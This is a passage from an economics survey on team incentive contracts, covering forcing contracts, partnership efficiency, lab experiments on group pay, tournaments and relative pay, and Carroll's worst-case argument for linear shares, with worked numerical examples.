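Even without luck, the bonus of 1 has a second equilibrium in which nobody works, like the joint bonus described earlier, because producing 2 alone would cost an agent 2 and earn him 1. There are also equilibria with unequal efforts. Efforts of 1.4 and 0.6 reach the target, and neither agent gains by changing his own, but together they cost 1.16, compared with 1 for equal efforts.

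Suppose an agent thinks his colleague will either supply an effort of 1 or do nothing. With a bonus of 1, he should work only if he puts the chance that his colleague works at 1/2 or more. With the bonus of 1/2 that gave the principal her profit of 1, he has to be certain. If she pays a larger bonus, he will work even when he is less sure of his colleague, but her profit falls. A bonus of 0.75 requires a chance of two thirds and leaves her 0.5. A bonus of 0.875 requires a chance of 57% and leaves her 0.25. She would earn the same 0.25 from linear shares, under which an agent's best effort does not depend on what his colleague does.

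Glover observes that optimal contracts for several agents typically create such extra equilibria, and that the agents may prefer one of them to the equilibrium the principal wants. Here, with any bonus above 1/2, both agents prefer the equilibrium in which they work, but they may not trust each other enough to reach it.

### An outsider who gains from failure

The bonus also gives the outsider a reason to want the team to miss its target. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, suggest this is why firms use such schemes less than direct supervision, which costs more. Suppose both agents expect a bonus of 1, and the outsider secretly offers one of them 1.2 to produce slightly less than he should. Output is 1.99, so nobody earns the bonus, and the outsider collects 1.99 and keeps 0.79 after the bribe. The bribed agent is also better off. The other agent has worked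 without pay, and if he expects this, he will not work.

The principal who pays bonuses of 1/2 and keeps 1 faces a similar temptation. For a bribe of a little over 1/2, she can collect nearly 2 and keep almost 1.5. Under affine pay, where each agent is paid total output minus 1, the outsider still gains from lower output. But a tiny shortfall then gains him only a tiny amount, whereas under the bonus it gives him the entire output.

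鵜野 discusses two replies to the argument. Martin Gaynor answered in 1989 that agents who can see output will know that something is wrong and can dismiss the principal, and that rivals will offer to do her job for less. He also suggested paying her a fixed fee, so that she gains nothing from a shortfall. Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller objected in 1992 that workers in most firms cannot dismiss their bosses, and that once luck affects output, a shortfall is no longer proof of a bribe. A principal on a fixed fee also has little reason to check the output carefully. Someone must still receive the forfeited money, and any recipient, even a charity, has the same reason to pay for failure. 鵜野 sides mostly with Hammond and Miller.

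### When partners can manage without an outsider

Holmstrom's impossibility result depends on smooth technology. Legros and Matthews (1993) found the exact condition under which partners can balance the budget and still work efficiently, and Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, restates it. Take any output y that one agent could bring about by changing his effort while everyone else works efficiently. For each agent, work out the effort this would take and its cost. Partners can achieve efficiency if, for every such y,

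y − (the sum of these costs) ≤ the largest possible surplus.

In the running example, an output of 1.9 corresponds to an effort of 0.9 by either agent, at a cost of 0.405. The left side is 1.9 − 0.81 = 1.09, which is more than 1, so the condition fails.

It holds in some natural cases. If the agents can choose only between an effort of 0 and an effort of 1, the only output to check below 2 is 1. The left side is then 1, and equal shares are enough. Legros and Matthews show that almost all partnerships with finitely many actions can be efficient. The reason is easiest to see when the agents' contributions differ. If one agent's work adds 1 and the other's adds 1.2, the total is 1 only if the second agent shirked. The partners can fine him and give the money to his colleague, which keeps the budget balanced.

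Efficiency is also possible when each agent's effort is useless without the other's. Let output be twice the smaller of the two efforts, with the same costs as before. The efficient efforts are again 1 each. Under equal shares, an agent who reduces his effort slightly from this level lowers output by twice the reduction and bears half of that loss, so his share falls by the full amount of the reduction. The efficient efforts are therefore an equilibrium under plain profit-sharing, but so is any lower effort that both agents choose.

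With smooth technology, Legros and Matthews show that partners can come close to efficiency if one of them occasionally slacks on purpose. In the running example, suppose agent 2 always chooses an effort of 1, while agent 1 chooses 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. Output is then 2 or 1, and the agents split it equally. Agent 1 nets 1/2 either way, so he is willing to choose at random. If output y is between 1 and 2, agent 1 receives 1/2 + (y − 1)²/2 and agent 2 receives the rest, so agent 1 gains nothing by choosing an effort between 0 and 1.

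Output falls below 1 only if agent 2 slackens on a day when agent 1 is idle, and agent 2 then pays agent 1 a fine. Agent 1 is idle one time in ten, so a fine of 2.2 is enough to deter agent 2 from slackening. The average surplus is 0.95, against 0.75 under equal shares. If agent 1 is idle only one time in a hundred, the surplus rises to 0.995, but the fine must be about 25. Agent 2 never pays the fine in equilibrium, but he must be able to, so limited liability restricts how close the partners can get to the maximum surplus.

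Legros and Matsushima (1991) show that when output is random and agents have limited liability, whether a partnership can be efficient depends on how much its members can pay on average, not on how much each can pay. If agents dislike risk, partners can use risk as a punishment. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is too low. It reaches the first best in more cases than any other contract that balances the budget.

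Miller finds another way to prevent shirking in teams of three or more. If one partner can see what at least one other does, he can report shirking, and the partners can give the shirker's pay to a third member, so the partner who reports gains nothing from a false accusation. This fails with only two partners, because the confiscated pay would have to go to the accuser.

### Group pay in the laboratory

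Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, compared several of these schemes in an experiment with 408 students at New York University. Students in groups of six each chose an effort e from 0 to 100 by typing a number, at a cost of e²/100. The group's output was the sum of the six numbers plus a random number between −40 and 40. Each unit of output was worth 1.5, so the efficient effort was 75. Each group played 25 rounds under one scheme and then 25 under another. After each round, the students saw their group's output but not one another's choices.

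When a group shared its revenue equally, each student's best choice of effort was 12.5, whatever the others did. Average effort started at 34.9 and fell to 18.6 by round 25, so the students were more generous than the theory predicts, but less so with experience.

Under the main forcing contract, the group shared its revenue if output reached 450, and otherwise each student received 1.125. An effort of 75 by each student was an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Because of the random number, a group at that equilibrium would miss the target about half the time. Nalbantian and Schotter calculated that a student would earn only 3.5 on average after his cost, while he could get 1.125 for certain by typing 0.

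Output in groups under the forcing contract tended to collapse once they had missed the target often enough. Nalbantian and Schotter compared these groups with others whose target was based on their own past output. After adjusting for how the groups began, they found that effort in the last five rounds was about 17 points lower under the forcing contract. Lowering the target to 240 or removing the random number did not make the forcing contract outperform its main alternative.

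That rival scheme was a contest between two groups. Each group shared its own revenue, and the group with the lower output paid the other a fixed sum. These groups produced more on average in the last rounds than groups with a forcing contract, and their results varied less. But no group scheme raised average output above 300 in the last five rounds, when the efficient level was 450.

Effort also depended on a group's history. In nearly every round, students who had first spent 25 rounds sharing revenue worked less under the next scheme than students who started with it. This fits the theoretical concern about trust, since a group that has learned to expect shirking has good reason not to risk effort on a joint target.

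Checking individuals worked better than any of the group schemes, but only if the checks were frequent. With a 70% chance of a check each round, median effort was the efficient 75. With a 30% chance, it was mostly close to zero. Only 30 students took part in this comparison. Nalbantian and Schotter also concede that real workers, unlike their students, can talk to and watch each other.

*Team Incentives* tested contests between teams inside a firm. Publishing a ranking of the teams lowered average productivity by 14%, while a tournament with prize money raised it by 24%. The ranking hurt only the least productive teams, and the prize helped only the most productive. Both also made workers more likely to team up with people of similar ability rather than with friends. The experiment did not include a bonus for reaching a fixed target, so it does not show whether the forcing contract would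 do better outside the laboratory.

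## Separate outputs: paying one agent on another's results

When each agent has a measurable result of his own, the principal can pay him on that result alone, such as a salesperson on his own sales, which removes the free riding described in the last section. Whether she should also use a colleague's result depends largely on what she can learn from it. When using it benefits her, the best scheme is often not affine.

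### What a colleague's result can reveal

Under Holmström's (1979) informativeness principle, an agent's pay should depend on an additional measure if it gives information about his effort that the existing measures don't. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of fifty years of work on pay for several agents, applies this principle to colleagues' results. The principal can ignore a colleague's result if it adds no information about whether the agent worked beyond what the agent's own result provides.

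For any pair of results, such as "the agent succeeds and his colleague fails", let P be its probability when both agents work, and Q its probability when the agent shirks and his colleague works. The colleague's result is informative about the agent's effort if Q/P changes with it while the agent's own result stays the same.

Risk neutrality and limited liability make the rule sharper. Suppose effort costs c, and the principal pays w for one pair of results and nothing otherwise. The agent works if w(P − Q) is at least c, so the smallest average pay that motivates him is

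wP = c/(1 − Q/P).

Fleckinger and colleagues prove that the cheapest contract pays only for the pair of outcomes with the lowest Q/P. When each agent either succeeds or fails, a contract with a single positive wage cannot be affine, because affine pay requires w11 + w00 = w10 + w01. Affine pay can therefore be optimal only if two or more pairs tie for the lowest ratio.

The contracts cost the same on average when the agents' results are independent and the agents are risk-neutral. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks, and work costs him 0.1. If he succeeds, Q/P is 1/2 whatever his colleague does. The principal can pay a piece rate of 0.25, a bonus of 0.3125 for joint success, or a prize of 1.25 for succeeding alone, and each costs her 0.20 per agent on average. If the agent is risk-averse, the piece rate is strictly best because the other two add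 randomness he dislikes. Kambhampati calls this the prediction of the canonical model. It does not easily explain why the salespeople described earlier, who worked alone, still received pay for their group's sales.

The same reasoning extends to more than two levels of output. Quintero Jaramillo (2004), in *Moral Hazard in Teams with Limited Punishments and Multiple Outputs*, finds that the cheapest way to motivate risk-neutral agents is to pay high bonuses only for extreme performances.

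### Shared luck

The tie breaks once the same two agents face a common shock, as in Che and Yoo's model and the earlier example of easy and hard conditions. With probability 0.2, conditions are good and both agents succeed whatever they do. Otherwise, each succeeds independently with probability 0.8 or 0.4, as before. The table gives the probability of each pair of results when the colleague works.

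| Agent's result | Colleague's result | If the agent works | If he shirks | Average pay needed if only this pair pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| success | success | 0.712 | 0.456 | 0.278 |
| success | failure | 0.128 | 0.064 | 0.20 |
| failure | success | 0.128 | 0.384 | no wage works |
| failure | failure | 0.032 | 0.096 | no wage works |

The cheapest scheme pays an agent only when it succeeds alone. Working raises the chance of this from 0.064 to 0.128, so the prize must be 0.1/0.064 = 1.5625, and average pay is 0.128 × 1.5625 = 0.20. That is the same as without the shock, because an agent can succeed alone only when conditions are not good.

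Under an affine contract, an agent's incentive to work depends only on how much working raises his overall chance of success, which is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 if he works and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 if he shirks. His success must therefore add at least 0.1/0.32 = 0.3125 to his pay, and a piece rate at that level costs 0.84 × 0.3125 = 0.2625 on average. A negative rate on the colleague's result would raise the average cost, because the principal would have to add a constant of the same size to keep pay from falling below zero. She would pay the constant every time but recover it only in the 84% of cases in which the colleague succeeds.

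The gap of 0.0625 is the piece rate multiplied by 0.2, the chance of good conditions, in which effort makes no difference. If conditions were good half the time, the piece rate would cost 0.45, while the prize for succeeding alone would still cost 0.20.

Limited liability causes all of this loss. If the agent could pay the principal after a failure, she could give him 0.15 for a success and charge him 0.1625 for a failure. This affine contract would motivate him and cost her 0.1 on average, which just covers his effort, so no scheme could cost less.

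If the agent is instead risk-averse, with utility equal to the logarithm of his pay, the best wage in this model is a constant plus a multiple of 1 − Q/P. That term is 0.36 when both agents succeed, 0.50 when he succeeds alone, and −2 whenever he fails. His own success therefore raises it by 2.36 if the other agent succeeds and by 2.50 if the other fails. An affine contract requires these two gains to be equal, and they differ by only 0.14, so with no limit on penalties an affine contract would be nearly optimal here.

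### Ranking the agents

A tournament bases pay only on how agents' outputs rank. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen gave the standard analysis in 1981. Suppose two agents each produce output equal to effort plus luck, a unit of output is worth 1, and effort e costs e²/2, so the efficient effort is 1. The winner receives W more than the loser. When both agents work equally hard, a little extra effort raises an agent's chance of winning at a rate h, the probability density at zero of the difference in their luck. Each agent works until his marginal cost e equals W·h, so the principal obtains an effort of 1 by setting W = 1/h. If each agent's luck is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, h is about 0.28 and W about 3.5.

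A piece rate of 1 produces the same effort. The tournament and the affine contract therefore do equally well when agents are risk-neutral and can afford to lose. Lazear and Rosen argued that firms may prefer the tournament because it is often cheaper to see who produced more than to measure how much each agent produced.

Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey, and Barry Nalebuff and Joseph Stiglitz, extended the comparison of tournaments and piece rates in 1983 to agents who dislike risk and share some luck. In a tournament, shared luck does not change the ranking, so the principal need not compensate agents for bearing it. But a tournament adds its own risk, since a small difference in private luck can decide a large prize, and with many contestants most win nothing. Fleckinger and colleagues explain that this is why tournaments do not always beat piece rates. An affine contract with a negative rate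 on the colleague's output can also remove shared luck from an agent's pay, as in the earlier model with correlated normal noise. Unlike in a tournament, pay then also depends on the margin of victory.

Tournaments can be expensive under limited liability. In the example with good conditions, a prize that the agents split on a tie must be 0.625, which costs 0.3125 per agent. That is more than the piece rate, because the agents share the prize even when both fail.

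Such a tournament costs less than an individual bonus only if the principal measures absolute performance badly. Fleckinger and colleagues suppose that with probability β she records two failures as two successes, but that she always recognizes when one agent outdid the other. With the earlier success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 and no shared luck, the tournament is cheaper only if β exceeds 5/6. Positive correlation between the agents' results lowers this threshold, to 0.625 at the highest correlation these success rates allow. Paying an agent only when he succeeds and the other fails would cost less than the tournament at any β.

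The tournament's fixed prize has a different advantage when only the principal judges performance. She could avoid paying an individual bonus by falsely claiming that an agent had failed, but she must award the tournament prize to someone. James Malcomson made this argument in 1984.

All these comparisons assume that the principal knows how each agent can affect the other's output. Dai and Toikka show that tournaments do badly in the worst case when she does not know this.

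### Colleagues who meet again

A prize for succeeding alone makes the agents compete, and they may agree to shirk instead. In the example with good conditions, each agent nets 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 on average when both work. If both shirk, each succeeds alone with probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.192 and earns 0.30 on average, at no cost. If they interact only once, neither can trust the other to shirk, because each does better by working. Agents who meet every day can sustain the agreement by threatening to go back to working. Raising the prize does not help the principal, because an agent is more likely to succeed alone when both shirk than when both work.

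Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul studied a fruit farm that switched from paying pickers relative to one another to paying each for their own output. The average worker's productivity rose by 50%. Under relative pay, the pickers, who could watch one another, had colluded to hold output down.

Che and Yoo showed in 2001 that the principal can benefit from long relationships by paying a bonus for joint success. They assume that the agents see each other's effort and value a payoff one period later at a fraction δ of its worth today.

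1. With a joint bonus of w, an agent earns 0.712w − 0.1 in each period in which both work.
2. If he shirks once, he earns 0.456w in that period. His colleague then shirks in every later period, and so does he, which leaves him 0.328w each time.
3. The colleague's threat is credible, because the bonus is too small to make it worth working beside a shirker.
4. The agent therefore works if 0.712w − 0.1 ≥ (1 − δ)·0.456w + δ·0.328w.

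The smallest such bonus is w = 0.1/(0.256 + 0.128δ). If the agents ignore the future, it costs the principal 0.278 on average, as in the table. At δ = 0.9 it costs 0.192, less than the 0.20 for a prize paid only to an agent who succeeds alone. The joint bonus becomes cheaper once δ passes about 0.78. Repetition cannot make the competitive prize cheaper, because under that scheme a colleague can punish an agent most harshly by working, which he already does.

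The colleague's threat can make joint pay worthwhile even if the results are uncorrelated. *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, by Arya, Fellingham and Glover, constructs an example in which joint pay gives managers a reason to monitor one another and a way to punish. In the example without shared luck, the joint bonus costs 0.138 at δ = 0.9, against 0.20 for a piece rate. If the agents could sign an enforceable agreement about effort, the joint bonus would cost 0.133. Airline data fit the theory. Performance improved when Continental Airlines introduced group incentives, and Marc Knez and Duncan Simester attributed this to closer monitoring within work groups.

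### Efforts that help or harm

Suppose now that each agent's work also raises his colleague's chance of success, and that their luck is independent. An agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.6 if only his colleague shirks and 0.4 if only he shirks. An agent who shirks while his colleague works lowers the chance that both succeed from 0.64 to 0.24. A joint bonus of 0.25, paid only if both succeed, is then enough to make each agent work, and its expected cost is 0.16.

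The best affine contract in this example is a plain piece rate, which costs 0.20. Adding a positive rate on the colleague's result would motivate the agent only half as much per unit of expected pay as the rate on his own result. The joint bonus does better because the principal can detect shirking best by looking at both results together. A prize for succeeding alone would not motivate the agent, since he succeeds alone 16% of the time whether he works or not.

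Fleckinger and colleagues prove the general rule for risk-neutral agents whose results are independent given their efforts. Joint pay is cheapest if one agent's effort raises the other's chance of success, and relative pay is cheapest if it lowers that chance, as when two retailers sell the same product to the same customers. They also note that when a joint bonus is best, the principal needs to know only whether everyone succeeded, so she loses nothing if she can see only the team's total.

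Hideshi Itoh (1991) treats help as a separate action with its own cost. Suppose working on his own task costs an agent 0.1, as before, and helping his colleague costs him a further 0.02. He succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and has help, 0.7 if he works without help and 0.4 if he shirks but has help. Under a piece rate nobody helps. An affine contract can induce help by adding a rate of 0.2 on the colleague's result to the 0.25 on the agent's own, for an expected payment of 0.36 per agent. A joint bonus of one third induces both actions for an expected payment of only 0.213, because the same payment rewards both.

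A prize for succeeding alone gives agents a reason to sabotage each other, a danger Lazear analysed in 1989. Under the prize of 1.5625, an agent who works gains 0.1 for every ten percentage points he takes off his colleague's chance of success in ordinary conditions. This equals his entire cost of effort, so sabotage would be worthwhile if it were at all easy. A piece rate gives him no reason to help or sabotage his colleague.

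### Luck that favours one agent at a time

Sometimes one agent's good luck is another's bad luck. Suppose that each month more customers go to one of two salespeople, who are equally likely to be the lucky one. The lucky one succeeds for certain if he works and with probability 0.6 if he shirks. The other succeeds with probability 0.6 if he works and 0.2 if he shirks. On average, each salesperson again succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works and 0.4 if he shirks, so a piece rate still costs 0.20.

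When both salespeople work, both succeed 60% of the time, and when one shirks this falls to 28%. The joint bonus is 0.3125, with an expected cost of 0.1875. A prize for succeeding alone would cost 0.25, because a salesperson who succeeds alone was probably lucky. The best scheme is therefore joint and again not affine, although it saves little over a piece rate. With neither limited liability nor risk aversion, it would save nothing.

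The rule that relative pay suits positive correlation and joint pay suits negative correlation holds only if effort does not affect how the agents' luck is correlated. Fleckinger (2012), in *Correlation and relative performance evaluation*, shows that when effort does affect it, the best scheme generally mixes relative and joint evaluation, and that under limited liability a higher correlation tends to favour joint pay.

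An example with two forecasters shows how this can happen. If both work, they study the same figures, so they are both right 76% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. If one shirks, he guesses, and his guess is right 40% of the time, independently of the other forecast. A prize for being the only one right would reward guessing, even though the results are strongly correlated when both work, because a forecaster is alone in being right 4% of the time if he works and 8% if he guesses. A joint bonus costs 0.173, against 0.20 for a piece rate. Shared failure is also a sign of work, since both are wrong 16% of the time if both work and 12% if one guesses. If the forecasters disliked risk, the principal would therefore pay more when they agreed than when they disagreed, even if both were wrong.

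### Agents who care about each other's pay

Basing an agent's pay partly on a colleague's result can be optimal even if that result reveals nothing about the agent's effort, because the agent may care what the colleague receives. Ray and Weretka (2024), in *Contracts with Interdependent Preferences*, study agents who each put a weight α on every other agent's welfare, positive among friends and negative among rivals. The agents' outputs are independent, so under standard theory each agent's pay would depend only on his own output.

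Their solution assigns a score to each set of results. An agent's own result contributes 1 − Q/P, as in the informativeness principle, and each colleague's result contributes the same quantity multiplied by α/(1 − α(n − 2)), where n is the number of agents. Pay rises with the score and is zero if the score is negative. An agent's pay therefore rises with his colleagues' results if the agents are friends and falls if they are rivals.

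In the earlier example of independent agents, a success contributes 0.5 and a failure −2. Suppose two rivals each put a weight of −0.2 on the other's payoff. The score is highest, at 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9, when one succeeds and the other fails. The principal pays only for that result, at an average cost of 0.1/0.9 = 0.111, compared with 0.20 for agents who do not care about each other. The cost is lower because each rival works partly to stop the other from winning. With a weight of −0.3, average pay would be 0.091, less than the cost of effort, so an agent free to leave would refuse the job. Friends with a weight of +0.2 receive a joint bonus that costs 0.167. Ray and Weretka prove that both rivalry and friendship lower the principal's wage bill if she need not worry about agents leaving.

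How close the contract is to linear depends on how risk-averse the agents are. In Ray and Weretka's main example, an agent who works produces output distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the score is linear in outputs. If the agents' utility is close to logarithmic, pay has a floor and rises nearly linearly with the score once the score is above zero. If they are less risk-averse, pay curves upward, and if they are risk-neutral, the contract pays only for the most extreme result.

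Friendship affects pay more than rivalry does in large teams, because each agent also cares about how his friends feel about their other friends. In a team of twenty, a weight of 0.04 makes pay rise with each colleague's output about 14% as strongly as with the agent's own. With a weight of −0.04, pay falls with each colleague's output, but only 2.3% as strongly as it rises with the agent's own. Joint pay has a drawback here too, since friends may have a second equilibrium in which nobody works.

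Other models assume that agents compare pay rather than welfare. DeMarzo and Kaniel study agents who want to keep up with the Joneses, and find that optimal pay protects them against falling behind their peers. This makes firms look as if they benchmark too little. The earlier model with correlated normal noise shows why. Suppose each agent values his own pay minus a fraction k of his colleague's. If shared luck is good and the colleague's pay rises, the agent feels worse off unless his own rises too. Let d and b be the rates on the colleague's output and on his own, and let ρ be the correlation. The contract that exposes him to the least risk sets

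d/b = (k − ρ)/(1 − kρ).

With a correlation of 0.8, d/b is −0.8 if the agent does not compare pay, −0.5 if k is 0.5, and 0 if k is 0.8. The contract remains affine, but an observer who ignored envy would think the firm had failed to filter out shared luck.

Itoh considers agents who dislike inequality whether they are behind or ahead. Fleckinger and colleagues report that if this dislike is strong enough, a joint bonus is best because it pays both agents the same. Agents who enjoy being ahead are cheaper to motivate with relative pay.

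### A fixed prize budget

The principal may also have to link the agents' pay because her money is limited. In *Luce contracts* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers 2024), she has a fixed budget and gains nothing by leaving any of it unspent. The agents work on independent tasks, and each chooses his own probability of success. Without the budget limit, no contract would do better than a piece rate. When the budget is too small to make any one agent certain to succeed, every optimal contract divides all of it among the agents who succeed.

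For example, suppose the budget is 1 and each of two agents can succeed with probability p at a cost of p². Under limited liability, a symmetric affine contract can raise an agent's pay by at most 1/2 when he succeeds, because the budget must cover both agents if both succeed. Each agent then chooses p = 0.25. If the principal instead gives the whole budget to an agent who succeeds alone and splits it equally when both succeed, each agent chooses p = 0.4. The best contract is based on relative performance and is not affine, even though the agents face no common shocks and cannot affect each other's results.

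Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that the principal can always find an optimal contract of a simple kind, which they call a Luce contract. She gives each agent a weight and, if necessary, a priority level. Among the agents who succeed, those with the highest priority share the budget in proportion to their weights.

Even for a principal without a budget limit, these contracts have the advantage of a smaller maximum payment. A piece rate would have to be 0.8 to make each agent choose p = 0.4. It would cost her 0.64 on average, the same as the equal split, but she would owe 1.6 instead of 1 when both agents succeeded. A bonus paid only when both succeeded would also cost 0.64 on average, but she would owe a total of 4 whenever they did.

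### When working must be the only equilibrium

Many of the schemes above are joint bonuses, which often leave a second equilibrium in which everyone shirks. Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) studies the cost of ruling that equilibrium out. Each member of a team performs one task. A task succeeds for certain if its agent works and with a lower probability if he shirks, and the project succeeds only if every task does. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays each agent a bonus if it does.

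Suppose there are three agents, work costs each of them 1, and a shirker's task succeeds half the time. If the other two work, an agent is willing to work for a bonus of 2, because his effort raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1. Bonuses of 2 each therefore support an equilibrium in which everyone works, but there is another in which everyone shirks. The principal can remove the shirking equilibrium in three steps.

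1. She pays one agent 8. Even if both others shirk, his effort raises the chance of success from 1/8 to 1/4, so he works whatever he expects of them.
2. She pays another agent 4. He knows that the first will work, so at worst his effort raises the chance from 1/4 to 1/2.
3. She pays the last agent 2, since he knows that both others will work.

Each bonus must be slightly above these figures to make the preference strict. The bonuses total 14, whereas equal pay would have to total 24 to make working the only equilibrium. Winter shows that the bonuses are this unequal even when the agents are almost identical. When their costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, and the largest goes to the agent with the lowest cost. The best scheme pays every agent a different amount if and only if the technology has increasing returns, meaning that each additional worker adds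 more to the chance of success than the one before.

This result is about inequality. It has no bearing on whether pay should be linear, because the project has only two outcomes, which makes every contract affine. If success is worth 50 to the principal and failure nothing, the three agents receive shares of 16%, 8% and 4%.

The inequality also depends on how the agents interact. If they can agree to change their behaviour together, the principal can pay each of them 2, because all three prefer the equilibrium in which everyone works. If they work one after another and can see what earlier agents did, an agent who shirks leads everyone after him to shirk, so the bonuses can be as low as 8/7, 4/3 and 2, in order of moving. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, finds that if the firm also chooses the production technology, its best scheme treats identical workers alike. Hoffman,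 Kambhampati and Kaplan (2023), in *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents*, show that agents who differ should sometimes receive the same pay, and that a wider gap in productivity can widen or narrow the gap in pay.

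## The worst-case argument for linear pay with one agent

The bonuses and prizes in the last two sections work only if the principal knows the relevant probabilities. A prize for succeeding alone can be the cheapest scheme or a useless one, depending on these probabilities, and she may have no way to learn them. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asks what she should do if she knows only part of the technology. His model has one agent, and the worst-case models of several agents build on it.

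### What a share guarantees

In Carroll's model, the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, and at least one of these produces more on average than it costs. The principal thinks the agent may have any other actions as well. Both are risk neutral, the agent has limited liability, and the worst result is worth 0. The principal chooses the contract with the highest expected profit in the worst case.

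Linear pay can guarantee the principal a positive profit even if the agent has a costless action that produces nothing, because he takes an unknown action only if it leaves him at least as well off as the known ones. Suppose he receives a third of output and a known action would earn him 400 on average after its cost. Whatever he does instead, his average pay must be at least 400. The principal keeps twice what he receives, so she can count on at least 800.

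More generally, let a known action produce E on average at a cost of c, and let the agent's share be α. The known action earns him αE − c. If he prefers an unknown action that produces E′ at a cost of c′, then αE′ − c′ is at least αE − c. Costs are never negative, so E′ is at least E − c/α. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of this, and her guarantee is

(1 − α)(E − c/α).

The principal cannot count on more, because the agent may have a free action that produces slightly more than E − c/α, and he would take it.

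The table applies the formula to a known action with E = 1 and c = 1/4. The last column shows what the principal earns if the agent's only other choice is to do nothing.

| Agent's share | Agent's payoff from the known action | Lowest average output | Guarantee | Profit if there are no unknown actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
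| 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.583 | 0.233 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.25 |

A larger share leaves the principal with less of each unit, but it also rules out more of the actions that would hurt her. To find the best balance, write the guarantee as E + c − (αE + c/α). The part in brackets is smallest when

α = √(c/E),

and the guarantee is then (√E − √c)². In the example this gives a share of 1/2 and a guarantee of 1/4.

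If the principal knows several actions, she bases the share on the one with the largest √E − √c. In the earlier example with results worth 0, 1 and 7, the moderate action produces 4 at a cost of 1, and the strenuous one produces 6 at a cost of 2. The strenuous action gives the larger difference, so the best share is about 0.58 and the guarantee is 1.07. The contract that paid 0, 1 and 3 has a guarantee of 0.

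This protection can reduce what the principal earns. In the table, a principal who was sure of the technology would pay a share of 1/4 and earn 0.75, but the share with the best guarantee would earn her only 0.50. Carroll therefore warns economists not to cite his theorem to justify assuming linear pay in models where the principal knows everything, because the best share there is generally different.

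### Why no other contract guarantees more

Many contracts guarantee the principal something, so justifying linear pay requires comparing it with all of them. Suppose the known action yields 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so that E is still 1, and let c again be 1/4. A capped commission pays the agent 3/4 for a result of 1 or 2. The known action then earns him 9/16 on average, or 5/16 after its cost. He might also have a free action that yields 1 with probability 5/12 and 0 otherwise, which would leave him equally well off. If he took it, the principal would keep only 1/4 each time the result was 1, or about 0.10 on average, and this is the amount the contract guarantees her.

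*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that paying the agent some fixed share of the result does at least as well as any such contract. Let the possible results be y1 = 0, y2, ..., yn, let wi be the pay for result yi, and let U be the most the agent can earn from his known actions.

1. Only the action that the agent takes affects the principal's profit, so it is enough to consider one unknown action at a time. The worst one has the probabilities and the cost that make her average profit as small as possible, while still giving the agent at least U. This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the constraints are all linear in the numbers to be chosen.
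2. Every linear program has a twin, called its dual, with the same solution value. Here the dual is to choose two numbers, λ ≥ 0 and μ, that make λU + μ as large as possible, subject to yi − wi ≥ λwi + μ for every result. Under this condition, the principal's profit on any result is at least λ times the agent's pay, plus μ. His average pay is at least U, so her average profit is at least λU + μ. With the best λ and μ, this figure is exactly her guarantee.
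3. Now raise the pay for each result until the condition holds with equality. Pay becomes (yi − μ)/(1 + λ), which is affine in output. It has not fallen for any result, so the agent can still earn at least U from his known actions. The same λ and μ still satisfy the condition, so the guarantee has not fallen either.
4. For the lowest result, which is worth 0, the condition implies that μ is zero or negative. The constant in the affine contract, −μ/(1 + λ), is therefore zero or positive. Removing it changes none of the agent's choices and saves the principal money. What remains is a share of 1/(1 + λ).

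For the capped commission, λ is 1/3 and μ is 0, so the procedure gives the agent an uncapped 3/4 of output. The principal pays more for a result of 2, yet her guarantee rises from 0.10 to 0.17. Lowering the agent's share to 1/2 then raises the guarantee to 0.25.

Carroll also reports a more direct argument, which he credits to Lucas Maestri. It replaces the contract with a share that costs the same on average when the agent takes the known action. For the capped commission, that share is 9/16. If the agent takes the known action, both average payoffs stay the same and the principal still earns 7/16, but her guarantee rises to 0.24.

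To see why the replacement works, suppose that under the share the agent prefers an unknown action with only a fraction θ of the known action's average output. Under the old contract, he might have an action that costs the same as this unknown one and yields the known action's results with probability θ and 0 otherwise. It would be at least as attractive to him as the unknown action is under the share, and it would leave the principal no better off. The principal's worst case under the share is therefore no worse than under the old contract. This argument works only when output is a single number. The proof with λ and μ also covers several measures of performance, which matters when there are several agents.

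Both proofs rely on how a share links the principal's payoff to the agent's. The principal doesn't know what the agent will do, but she knows the least he will accept. Under a share of α, she earns (1 − α)/α for every unit he receives, so a lower bound on his payoff gives a lower bound on hers. Every other contract's guarantee also comes from a link of this kind, the inequality in step 2, but for some results that inequality is strict. She can pay more for those results without lowering her guarantee, and the extra pay may make the known actions more attractive. If every known action other than doing nothing for free can produce every result, Carroll shows that only linear contracts are optimal. Otherwise a nonlinear contract can do equally well. If the known action yielded only 0 or 2 with equal chances, a bonus of 1 for a result of 2 and nothing for a result of 1 would also guarantee 1/4.

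### What the result needs

Without limited liability, the principal could again sell the output to the agent, here for a fixed fee of 3/4, and guarantee herself the entire surplus. That contract is affine, with a rate of 1 and a negative constant. Limited liability rules out the negative constant and reduces her guarantee to 1/4.

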